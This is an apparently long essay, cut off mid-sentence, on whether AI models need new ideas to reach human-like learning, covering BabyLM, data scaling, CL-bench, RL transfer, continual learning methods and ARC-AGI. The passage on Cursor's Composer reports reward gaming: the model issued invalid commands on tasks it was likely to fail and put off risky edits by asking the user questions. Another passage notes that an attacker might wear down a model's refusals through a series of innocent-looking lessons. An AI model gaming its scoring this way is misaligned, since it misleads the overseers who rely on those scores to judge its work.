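The BabyLM Challenge makes the comparison fairer by giving models about as many words as a child gets. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which teams in the main track could train models on 100 million words and go over them about ten times. The standard collection contains 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest comes from simple encyclopedia articles and recorded conversations.

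The models did very well on a grammar test made up of sentence pairs such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. Some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports similar success in Quebec French, where a model trained within the same word limit scored 86% on a comparable test.

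The models were weaker in other areas. They did worse than people on a set of language-understanding tasks, and scored only a little above the 50% expected from guessing on a test of basic world knowledge. They were also much worse than children at noticing when a speaker breaks the conventions of conversation, for example by saying something irrelevant.

They couldn't reliably learn from examples in a prompt either, so the organizers had to train each model further on some of the tests. Learning from a prompt, called in-context learning, is the fastest way today's models can learn something new. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the parts of a network responsible for it develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 20 to 40 times as much language as a person hears in childhood.

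Progress has been uneven. In 2025, the main track's winner on language tasks scored 58.4, while the previous year's winning design scored up to 63.0 when the organizers retrained it for comparison. An ordinary GPT-2 scored 55.4. The previous year's design learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words, so the training method does make a difference at this scale.

*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for that year in English, Dutch and Chinese. Edman and Fraser (2026) report in *Qwenfant* that their entry beat its baseline by 11 points and was in first place when they submitted it. Part of the gain came from having a large language model summarize and translate the training text. This is good evidence that concise text is better for training, but the model that wrote it had already learned from far more than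 100 million words. Parents have also learned a lot before they talk to their children, although not on that scale.

### Whether larger models need less data

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that larger networks need fewer tokens to reach a given level of error. If this effect were strong enough, the gap between networks and people in how much data they need to learn would close as networks grew.

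The Chinchilla formula gives a rough idea of its strength. Chinchilla has a reducible error of about 0.25 on the published constants. In an infinitely large network, the term A/N^α disappears and the shortage of text accounts for all the reducible error. To match Chinchilla, this network needs:

B/D^β = 0.25, which gives D ≈ 320 billion tokens

So making the network infinitely large would reduce the text it needs by a factor of about four, or about seven under the corrected fit. Both reductions are small compared with a gap of 10,000-fold or more.

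Even this may be too generous, because DeepMind fitted the formula to runs with plenty of fresh text. With little text, a big network trained in the usual way starts to memorize it. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, with no limit on computation but only 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, fairly close to what a child gets. Repeating the text more helped at first but then made the models worse, and a network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

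Two old techniques fixed much of this. The first, weight decay, keeps pulling the network's weights toward zero, which makes memorizing harder. The largest networks did best with about 30 times the usual weight decay, and with this stronger setting larger networks again did better than smaller ones. The second technique is to train several networks separately and average their predictions. This probably helps because each network learns somewhat different patterns from the same text. The standard method's lowest error was 3.75. With strong weight decay, the fitted curves approach 3.43 as the network grows, and with averaging as well they approach 3.17.

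The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17. That figure is extrapolated twice, to infinitely large networks and to infinitely many of them. The best combination that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five networks of 1.4 billion weights each, matched the standard method with 3.75 times as much text. They also trained a single small network to imitate a group of eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit, so a company wouldn't have to run all eight for every customer.

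Computing power can therefore replace some data. But the fitted curves for the old and new methods fall at almost the same rate as the amount of text increases, which suggests that the saving stays at about five times however much text there is. Taken at face value, that saving would cut the ratio from 270,000 to about 52,000.

A later paper, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller additional gain from also training the network on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which stops it from relying on accidental details of a particular passage. Adding this to strong weight decay reduced error as much as having about 1.3 times as much text would. The reduction in error grew with the size of the network, from 0.006 at 72 million weights to about 0.03 at 1.4 billion. The paper also found that a shortage of text hurts large networks more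 than small ones. The Chinchilla formula can't represent this because it adds separate penalties for limited text and limited network size.

Xu and colleagues' comparison of diffusion and ordinary language models gives reason to be cautious about claimed breakthroughs. Diffusion models learn by filling in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage, and other researchers had found that they learn more from scarce text than ordinary models do. Xu and colleagues first reproduced this result, with errors of 3.60 for the diffusion model and 3.88 for the ordinary one. With stronger weight decay, the errors fell to 3.48 and 3.42, which suggests that most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage had come from poor settings on the ordinary model.

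All these experiments used small networks, and nobody has shown how the same methods would perform in a network with a trillion weights. So far they have reduced the data needed by a factor of a few, through what is clearly engineering rather than a conceptual breakthrough. A system that learned as much as a person does, from as little data as a child receives, would need far better methods.

### Learning a new subject from the prompt

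*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a pre-trained model learns something new. It uses 500 documents, written by experts, containing information that models could not have learned in pre-training. One sets out the legal system of an invented country, including its precedents, and the model must decide cases under it. Others describe new programming languages, explain how to operate unfamiliar equipment, or present experimental data from which the model must work out the underlying law. The documents and questions average about 10,000 tokens.

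Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the documents, it solved less than 1%, so the tasks depend on new information. The models did worst, averaging 11.8%, on tasks that involve finding patterns in data or working inside a simulated environment. These tasks are the closest to learning from examples, since in the others the document mostly states the rules.

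These scores look worse than they are because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of its requirements, which number about 17 on average. *ContextGuard* (2026) notes that a model can follow the main line of reasoning and still fail because of a few scattered details. If the requirements were independent, a model that met 92% of them would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. A new employee who missed 8% of the requirements would be doing careless work, but that wouldn't mean she had failed to learn the rules.

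Follow-up studies help to distinguish failures to learn from carelessness. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the document, and most were stated outright, but twelve existing methods for making better use of the document brought limited gains. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), a system wrote itself instructions from each document, which raised GPT-4.1's score from 11.1% to 16.5%. *CL-bench Life* (2026) uses messier material, such as four months of bank statements in which the model has to find the largest recurring waste of money. Giving the models more than about eight attempts helped little, so bad luck on a single attempt doesn't explain the low scores.

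GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, and OpenAI has released much stronger models since, so the scores show a weakness at that time and can't show a permanent limit. There is still a theoretical reason to expect some dependence on earlier training. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), a model can learn a new task from its prompt only if the task is at least somewhat related to those in its pre-training. People presumably face a similar limit, so the argument is about how different a new task can be from earlier ones and still be learned.

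### Whether practice in one subject helps in another

Learning from little data and transferring a skill are separate abilities. One player might become good at chess after 50 games without getting any better at Go, while another might need a million games of chess but then pick up any board game in an afternoon. Amodei hopes that reinforcement learning will produce models like the second player, with practice on enough different tasks leading to general ability.

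Several experiments have trained a model with RL on one kind of task and tested it on others, with some encouraging results. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained only on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though it learned the games themselves rather poorly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model with four billion weights to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, using a program to check each one. Its score on MATH-500, which has 500 problems of a different type, rose from 13% to 65%. Most of this gain came from a first stage of imitating worked examples, and RL added the last ten points.

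The transfer seems to depend a lot on what the model already knew. *When Domains Interact* (2026) gave a model RL practice in one of four areas at a time. Its score on MATH-500 rose by about 20 points whichever area it practised, but its logic and puzzle scores hardly moved unless it had practised logic or puzzles. Similarly, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that practice in other areas improved results in mathematics, programming and science, but helped little with logic, simulation and questions about tables. It attributes the difference to pre-training, which includes much more of the first group than the second. Even in mathematics and programming, scores rose less on the harder tests.

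If that explanation is right, practice with puzzles makes a model better at using the algebra it picked up in pre-training, rather than teaching it algebra. This is valuable in a product but helps little in a subject that pre-training barely covered.

Other studies found that practice in one subject often brings little or no improvement in others. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that mathematics practice steadily improved performance on new mathematics problems but brought only marginal gains in programming and science, and that larger models became worse at a type of logic puzzle. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), mathematics practice raised one model's average score on puzzles from about 9% to 24% but made it worse at programming. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that mathematics and programming help each other because they use similar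 reasoning, but neither helps with questions that depend mainly on knowledge.

The results of these studies conflict for both puzzles and programming, probably because the studies used different models, training data and tests. A model that starts at 9% may also improve a lot just by learning to format its answers correctly. The safest conclusion is that transfer happens, but inconsistently.

This evidence doesn't refute Amodei's claim, but it doesn't give it much support either. Most of these experiments use small models and practice in a single area, whereas his claim depends on variety. A proper test would be to train a large model on, say, 50 occupations and measure how much less practice it needed for the fifty-first. If the practice needed for a new occupation kept falling as the number of occupations rose, that would be good evidence that breadth leads to general learning. If it stayed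 the same, companies would have to pay for training in each new occupation separately.

### Whether copying makes up for slow learning

The best reply to this is that a model has to learn a job only once. Every new accountant needs years of training, while a company can copy a trained model a million times for little more than the cost of running the copies. Even if the model needs 100,000 times as much practice as a person, its owner can spread the cost of training over all the copies.

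Suppose it costs $50 million to collect practice tasks for an occupation and train a model on them. If the occupation has a million workers, that is $50 per worker, which is tiny compared with their salaries. If it has 200 workers worldwide, it is $250,000 each, which may still be worth paying if they earn a lot and the work doesn't change. This is essentially Douglas and Bricken's argument about office work, and it seems right for large, stable occupations with plenty of records. For those occupations, sample efficiency affects the cost of automation more than whether it can happen.

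The reply is weaker where there is little data to buy. A specialist in a rare disease may see 20 cases a year, and copying the model doesn't create more patients. Copies working in different hospitals could pool their cases, so a disease that one doctor rarely sees might provide thousands of examples worldwide. But some events are rare everywhere. There have been few banking crises and no crewed missions to Mars, and a simulation of either includes only what its designers thought of.

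Existing knowledge can reduce the amount of new data a model needs. Kim and colleagues trained a pre-trained model further on mathematical text. By repeating the text and averaging eight models, they got slightly better results from 4 billion tokens than ordinary training got from 73 billion. This saving was much larger than the one they found when training from scratch. But 4 billion tokens is still about 3 billion words, or 30 times what a child hears while growing up, and the model already knew some mathematics.

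Private information is difficult for another reason, which is that it differs from company to company. A company's pricing rules, its customers' habits and the history of a troublesome machine may exist only in its own files and its employees' heads. Training a model on one company's records doesn't teach it another's rules, so the cost of training can't be spread across a million copies. The company can instead put its documents in the prompt, as CL-bench does in imitation. The low scores of late 2025 suggest that this then worked badly for tasks where every detail mattered, though a company could accept some mistakes if a person checked the result.

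In some jobs the information also goes out of date. If a tax authority changes its rules in January, an accountant can read 40 pages of guidance and apply them the same week, but a model trained on last year's practice tasks has learned answers that are now wrong. Some CL-bench documents contain deliberately altered facts and definitions, so that they conflict with what a model has already learned, and Dou and colleagues found that ignoring the document was a major cause of failure. Retraining would fix the problem, but only after someone had written new tasks, and by then the rules might have changed again.

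Hardly any job consists entirely of such work. Most of what the accountant does in January follows rules that haven't changed for years, and a model can learn those from old records even if it learns slowly. A model that handles only that part could take over many of her hours, but her employer would still need somebody to read the 40 pages.

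## Learning and remembering after training

A model that reads 40 pages of new tax guidance in its prompt no longer has them in the next session, unless the software running it supplies them again. An accountant who reads the same pages in January still knows them in March, and by then she has also learned which clients tend to get the guidance wrong. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that many researchers see the lack of this continual learning as a big obstacle to AGI, and perhaps the biggest. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also lists continual learning among the things still missing, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*.

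### The saxophone student

Patel gave the best-known version of the argument in June 2025, in an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise, and less because of their raw intelligence. A model does none of this from one session to the next. Its first attempt at a task may be better than an average person's, but its hundredth will be about as good as its first. Patel concludes that such a system can do many of the separate tasks in a job but can't do the whole job.

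He was writing partly from the experience of spending over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy up transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions could become good once the session included a few paragraphs he had rewritten, but he had to start again in the next session.

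Patel compares this with learning the saxophone. A child blows into the instrument, listens to the result and adjusts. Suppose instead that a teacher sends her away at her first mistake and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having touched a saxophone. She fails too, so the teacher improves the notes for the student after her. Patel says nobody would learn the saxophone this way, but that users have no other way to teach a model.

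The comparison is most convincing for physical skills. Much office knowledge, such as which clients pay late or how a company wants its reports laid out, can go into notes. Patel's example from programming is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which summarizes long sessions. It would often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for it. A better summary would have prevented this. But he claims more broadly that much of what workers learn is tacit, so they couldn't write it down. The argument depends on how much office work relies on tacit knowledge, which Patel doesn't try to measure.

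If Patel is right, Bricken was wrong to expect AI to automate white-collar work within five years even if AI progress stalled. Patel guessed that less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear after such a stall. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's essay that he expected similar dates but saw no fundamental difference between RL and the way people learn at work. In his view, people mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and a model could do the same. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each adjustment, but he thinks both are improving. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks. Models at that time could not match a programmer given only three hours, which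 is too short for months of accumulated experience to explain the gap.

### Long contexts and notes

Another reply is that a model doesn't need to change its weights if it can keep everything in its context. Patel describes this argument in a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful. If six months of experience fitted into the context window, the model could consult all of it before every decision. Models also already learn much faster from their context than from training.

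Keeping experience in context takes a lot of storage. A transformer stores intermediate results for every token in its context and uses them to process later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, these take up about 320 kilobytes per token. An hour of video takes about a million tokens, so a video record of six months' work, or roughly 1,000 hours, would need about 320 terabytes. Training compresses information far more. Llama's weights hold an average of about 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training text, so the context uses some 35 million times as much storage per token.

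A written record of the same six months would be much smaller than the video, and researchers have several working methods for shrinking the stored results. But Patel also thinks compression is part of learning, and that people get better at a job by keeping a few insights and forgetting most of the detail. He points to the rare people who can recall tables of random numbers years later but struggle with abstractions and metaphors.

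External memory files hold a compressed, written record of a model's experience. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the system turns the feedback from each task into short written lessons, stores them outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the context for later tasks. The model's weights never change. In one version, the only feedback was whether the finished task was right or wrong. The researchers also tested two different models on tasks that neither could solve unaided, giving each the other's lessons, and found that the lessons transferred.

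That result goes against the saxophone comparison, because the notes did help the next student. It doesn't show how much a model can learn from notes. They work only if the model can put the lesson into words and the system recognises when it applies. That may be good enough for a great many office tasks, and a manager can read the notes and delete the wrong ones.

### Why new learning overwrites old

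Changing the weights would make the learning part of the model itself. The difficulty is that the same weights serve many tasks, and a tiny network with two weights, a and b, is enough to show what goes wrong. It receives two numbers, x and z, and its output is:

a·x + b·z

Suppose the old task is to output 10 when x and z are both 1, and training has set a = 4 and b = 6. The new task is to output 7 when x is 1 and z is 0. The network outputs 4, so training raises a until it reaches 7. Training doesn't change b, because b has no effect when z is 0. The network now gets the new task right, but on the old task it outputs 7 + 6 = 13 instead of 10.

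The network could have learned both tasks, since it gets both right with a = 7 and b = 3. Training would find those values if it kept alternating between the two examples. Training on the new example alone can't find them, because that example contains no information about the old task.

Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting and first saw it in very small networks more than 35 years ago. Transformer contrasts it with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that overlap very little, while the neocortex changes slowly.

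Forgetting is a matter of degree. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) cites evidence that a model forgets in proportion to how much an update changes it. In the paper's experiments, models learned one fact after another, each through an update to weights that earlier updates had already changed. Even after a model stopped giving a fact as its answer, it sometimes still assigned that fact a higher probability than it had before learning it. Some forgotten knowledge may therefore still be in the weights but hard to retrieve.

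### What frequent retraining costs

Alternating between old and new examples works for large models too, so a company can mix its old training data with records of recent work and retrain at intervals. A co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, described this approach in a reply to Patel. In the scenario, companies add a training run every week and eventually every day, with more and more data from real jobs, until a more elegant method replaces this one. The co-author gave even odds of flexible learning on the job by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate.

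Trajectory, a start-up whose founders came from companies including Google DeepMind and Apple, already sells something similar. According to Infobae's *La nueva apuesta de exinvestigadores de Apple y Google* (2026), the company adapts an openly available model to each client and periodically retrains it on its failures in daily use. For Decagon, which makes customer-service assistants, those failures are conversations the assistant had to hand to a person.

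Retraining has drawbacks that a human employee's learning doesn't. Whatever a user teaches the model doesn't become part of it until the next version comes out. The company also has to collect records of private work, and the model may memorise some of them. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues mention a password-like access key and a customer's billing record as things a learning system might retain. Finding and deleting such a record is much harder in a network's weights than in a notes file.

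Testing may be the largest burden of updating a model after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that an update forfeits the model's certification, and that this matters more than the computing time. A released model's benchmark report, safety review and tests with other software all refer to one exact set of weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues say a learning system should ideally be tested after every update, but that this is infeasible when each user's copy changes often and in different ways.

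Small changes can also have odd side effects. In one of their examples, a developer rewarded a model for having a "Nerdy" personality, and the model began mentioning goblins more often. That was harmless, but the same process could weaken a model's refusal to help with something dangerous, and an attacker might cause this deliberately through a series of innocent-looking lessons. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference talk, adds that many methods for making models behave well assume a single, unchanging base model.

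*In-Cell Learning* proposes a way for 4-bit models, whose weights have been rounded to save space, to keep learning without changing the released file. It offers a proof that training can't alter the file and supports the rest of its argument with six measurements, though one step is still open. An unchanged file would simplify record-keeping, but a model that has learned something will behave differently, so the old safety review would not fully cover it.

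### Writing new knowledge into the weights

The standard defence against forgetting is replay, in which the company stores old examples outside the model and mixes some of them into every update. *CLaaS* (2026) does this with past interactions from deployment, reusing them in further RL updates so that the model can learn from each one more than once. The weakness of replay is that the amount of material to replay keeps growing. A modern model has also been through many stages of training, and the replayed examples have to preserve what it learned in all of them.

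Other methods limit how the weights can change. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, estimates which weights the old tasks depend on most and slows changes to them. In the two-weight example, it would protect the weight a, and the network would then struggle to learn the new task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones. With LoRA, a network forgets less than with ordinary training but also learns less.

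Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to choose the weights more precisely. They took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced part of its middle layer with a memory of one million slots, each holding some trainable numbers. For each token, the network looks up only a few slots. A new fact should go into slots that this fact uses heavily and other text hardly uses, so the training program gives each slot a score:

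score = (the slot's share of all lookups for the new fact) × log(1,001 / (n + 1))

Here n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary text also use the slot. If all 1,000 use it, the logarithm is zero and training doesn't change the slot. If only ten do, the slot's share is multiplied by about 4.5. The program then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then tested it on a separate set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training of all the weights, by 71% with LoRA, and by only 11% with the sparse method. The model learned the new facts at least as well with the sparse method as with the other two. This is a large improvement over strong alternatives, but the model was hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones, and the experiment tested only facts. Learning how a particular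 editor likes her videos cut may involve changes that don't fit neatly into a few hundred slots.

*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) found that the approach also works when researchers add the memory to an existing pre-trained model, so a company could use it without repeating pre-training. The sparse method again caused little forgetting. With ordinary training, the model learned little and its results on school mathematics problems became much worse. Jessy Lin is now at Engram, a start-up that wants to train the context of a particular job into a model's weights. She told the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, in its *Memory and Continual Learning*, that models are now limited more by how well they understand new and changing situations than by raw intelligence.

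In Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the model writes its own training material. Their method, called SEAL, has four steps:

1. The model reads a passage and lists things that follow from it.
2. A training program adjusts the model on the list, using LoRA.
3. The program removes the passage and asks the model questions about it.
4. RL rewards the model for lists that led to better answers.

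They tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion weights.

| What the model trained on | Questions answered correctly without the passage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own list, before RL | 39.7% |
| The passage and a list by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own list, after RL | 47.0% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. After RL, the small model wrote slightly more useful training material for itself than a far larger model did. But even the best version of SEAL got more than half the answers wrong, although Zweiger and colleagues had picked passages simple enough for the model to understand fully when they were in its prompt.

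The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as SEAL trained it on new ones. Its results on the earlier passages declined but didn't collapse, and nothing in the method was designed to prevent forgetting. Scoring each trial list took 30 to 45 seconds because the program had to train and test a model every time. The method also needs questions with known answers for each passage, which are rarely available in ordinary work.

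Google researchers changed the network's design instead. When a transformer is in use, its context changes with every token, but its weights don't change at all. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes a network whose parts change at a range of speeds in between. The fast-changing parts handle the immediate context, slower parts learn lasting patterns, and the deepest layers stay mostly fixed. The changing parts store new information in their weights while the model is in use. The prototype, Hope, builds on Titans, an earlier Google design with a memory module that changes as the model reads.

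Hope predicted text better than a standard transformer and scored higher on common-sense questions, according to IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory*. Hope and Titans also beat two rival designs at finding a planted detail in a long text. That test doesn't show that either could remember a job for six months, and Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting. Of these methods, Nested Learning comes closest to a new principle of learning. The others rearrange or restrict the kind of training that companies already use.

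### Products that learn from their users

At least one company already updates the weights of a widely used model based on how people use it. Cursor makes software for programmers, and its Tab model suggests the next edit to a file. Tab learns from whether users accept or reject its suggestions and handles over 400 million requests a day, according to RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025).

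Cursor then applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into scores and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version to check that nothing important has got worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new version several times a day. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

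Real users also gave Composer new ways to cheat. Cursor at first threw out any example containing an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both habits and changed the scoring. If a model learned separately for each user, thousands of versions could develop such habits with no engineer watching.

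Cursor's five-hour cycle is much faster than ordinary retraining, so the claim that models can't learn after release is out of date. But Composer learns what large numbers of programmers have in common. If one company names its files in an unusual way, its programmers' corrections are a tiny part of those billions of tokens. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations. Patel makes the same distinction in his 2026 essay, where he says every model that has successfully learned in use so far has learned one thing from millions of people.

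### An engineering gap or a missing principle

Forgetting by itself increasingly looks like an engineering problem. Replay, sparse updates and frequent testing all reduce it, and Cursor combines frequent updates and testing in a working product. Sutton goes further, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas behind an algorithm he helped develop, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build systems that learn from their own experience, but it has not yet reached its target of a continually learning network with a trillion weights.

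Learning one person's job from the few corrections she has time to make is much harder. Patel points out that this requires sample efficiency as well as continual learning, because a single job provides too little data for today's training methods. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to build continuous learning into language models. A year later he could list several, and he no longer thought the network's design was the main obstacle.

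The one he discusses most is on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has worked with an editor for a week and now makes good suggestions because all her corrections are in its context. A copy without that context attempts a new editing task. At each token, the training program compares the probabilities that the two versions assign and adjusts the copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the experienced version's. The copy gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end, and nobody has to write a test for whether the edit was good. If this works reliably, it would use existing techniques to turn fast, temporary learning into lasting learning.

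It can only preserve what the model learned in its context. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 a model might work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs up and then absorb what it had learned. Anthropic's leaders have been more confident. Amodei said in 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems, and Douglas predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, as Transformer reports. Cursor's results don't amount to such a solution if solving continual learning means that a model can learn an individual job the way a new employee does.

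On present evidence, the remaining problem seems somewhat more likely to be one of engineering than a missing principle, mainly because researchers have several plausible methods they haven't yet tried together at full scale. But the evidence is thin on the most important points, since the experiments with SEAL and sparse memory used small models and mostly taught them facts, and Cursor's system needs an enormous number of users.

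A trial in a real job could separate the two explanations. An employer would have a leading model do one job for six months, with only the feedback a new employee would get. The model would update its weights each night using today's methods. Testers would then clear its context, take away its notes and test it on new tasks from the same job, tasks from the first month and its older general abilities. They would compare it with a human newcomer and with a copy of the model that kept its original weights but could use its notes.

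If the updated model did about as well as the newcomer and had forgotten little, continual learning would have needed only engineering. One failure would prove little, since the engineers might have chosen poor settings. But suppose results stopped improving well short of the newcomer's even as the models and the computing budget grew, and a different learning rule then closed the gap using the same six months of experience. That would be strong evidence of a missing principle. If the model with notes matched the newcomer, a system could do the job without any lasting change to its weights, and Patel's argument would fail for that kind of work.

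## Benchmarks that were said to need new ideas

Researchers have built short tests that they expected existing methods to fail. The best known are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Language models at first scored close to zero on each of the three versions, but newer models have come close to a perfect score on all three. Whether this counts against the need for new ideas depends on how the newer models differ from the earlier ones.

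### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because engineers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is good at learning, since nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program may play well only because clever people designed it to.

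He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his formula averages this ratio over many tasks:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalization difficulty measures how far a task goes beyond the situations the system has practised. Priors are the relevant knowledge it started with, and experience is the information it got from practice. If two systems become equally good at an equally difficult task, but one used 100 times as much knowledge and practice, that system is one-hundredth as intelligent on that task by this measure.

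The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. This is stricter than the working definition.

An ARC puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see colours, while a language model usually receives digits. In this made-up example, 0 is black, 3 is green and 6 is magenta:

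```
Example 1:   3 0 0      0 0 0
             0 0 0  ->  0 0 0
             0 0 0      3 0 0

Example 2:   0 0 0      0 0 0
             0 6 0  ->  0 0 0
             0 0 0      0 6 0

Test:        0 3 0      ? ? ?
             0 0 6  ->  ? ? ?
             0 3 0      ? ? ?
```

After the first example, the rule could be to move every coloured square down two rows, or to turn the grid upside down. The second example rules out both, because the 6 moves down only one row, and turning the grid upside down would keep it in the middle. The simplest remaining rule is that coloured squares fall to the bottom.

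In the test grid, two 3s share a column, which neither example covers. Most people would assume that the upper square lands on the lower one, as a solid object would. The answer is then 0 0 0 in the top row, 0 3 0 in the middle and 0 3 6 at the bottom.

The puzzles require only basic knowledge about objects and simple geometry, and each has its own rule, so memorizing old puzzles should help little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest version, lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer. It argues that language models alone did badly because a base model can only recall and blend patterns from its training data, so it fails even an easy puzzle if the rule is new to it. On this view, more text gives a model more patterns but not the ability to work out a rule for itself.

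### The first two versions

The winner of the first ARC contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Language models did worse: according to Chollet's December 2024 post for ARC Prize, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although companies had made their models far larger in between.

The same post announced that o3, OpenAI's successor to o1, had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

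The main change was reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. A model that writes out its reasoning at length can propose a rule, check it against the examples and try another if it fails. Extra computation also helped, though a 172-fold increase added only 12 percentage points. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so part of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format. Contest entrants had reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers.

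ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take several steps of reasoning. People need about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. In May 2025 the released version of o3 scored 3.0%. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 92.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Better reasoning probably explains much of this rise, but training aimed at the test may explain some of it. A program can check the answer to an ARC puzzle, so a company could have a model invent millions of puzzles, solve them and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The ARC Prize team believes something like this happened with both early versions of the test, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 called 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither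 ARC nor the colours.

That is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in Gemini's training data, but much weaker evidence that Google generated millions of new ones, because the public puzzles have been on the internet for years. If companies did train this way, they were doing what Chollet calls buying skill. Sutskever suspects the same practice on other tests.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to find out what they do by trial and error. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the games private and designed them to differ from the public ones, so that practising on the public games would help less.

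The scoring rewards players who learn quickly. If a typical human player finishes a level in h moves and the AI system takes a moves, the system's score for that level is:

(h / a)²

A system that takes 20 moves where the person took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count more. A total of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean that a model finished one game in 200.

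At first ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten human players, and the best model scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The paper's April revision used a player nearer the middle instead, and the best score rose to 0.50%. ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of its ten testers finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public games.

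The leading scores on the private games then rose very quickly:

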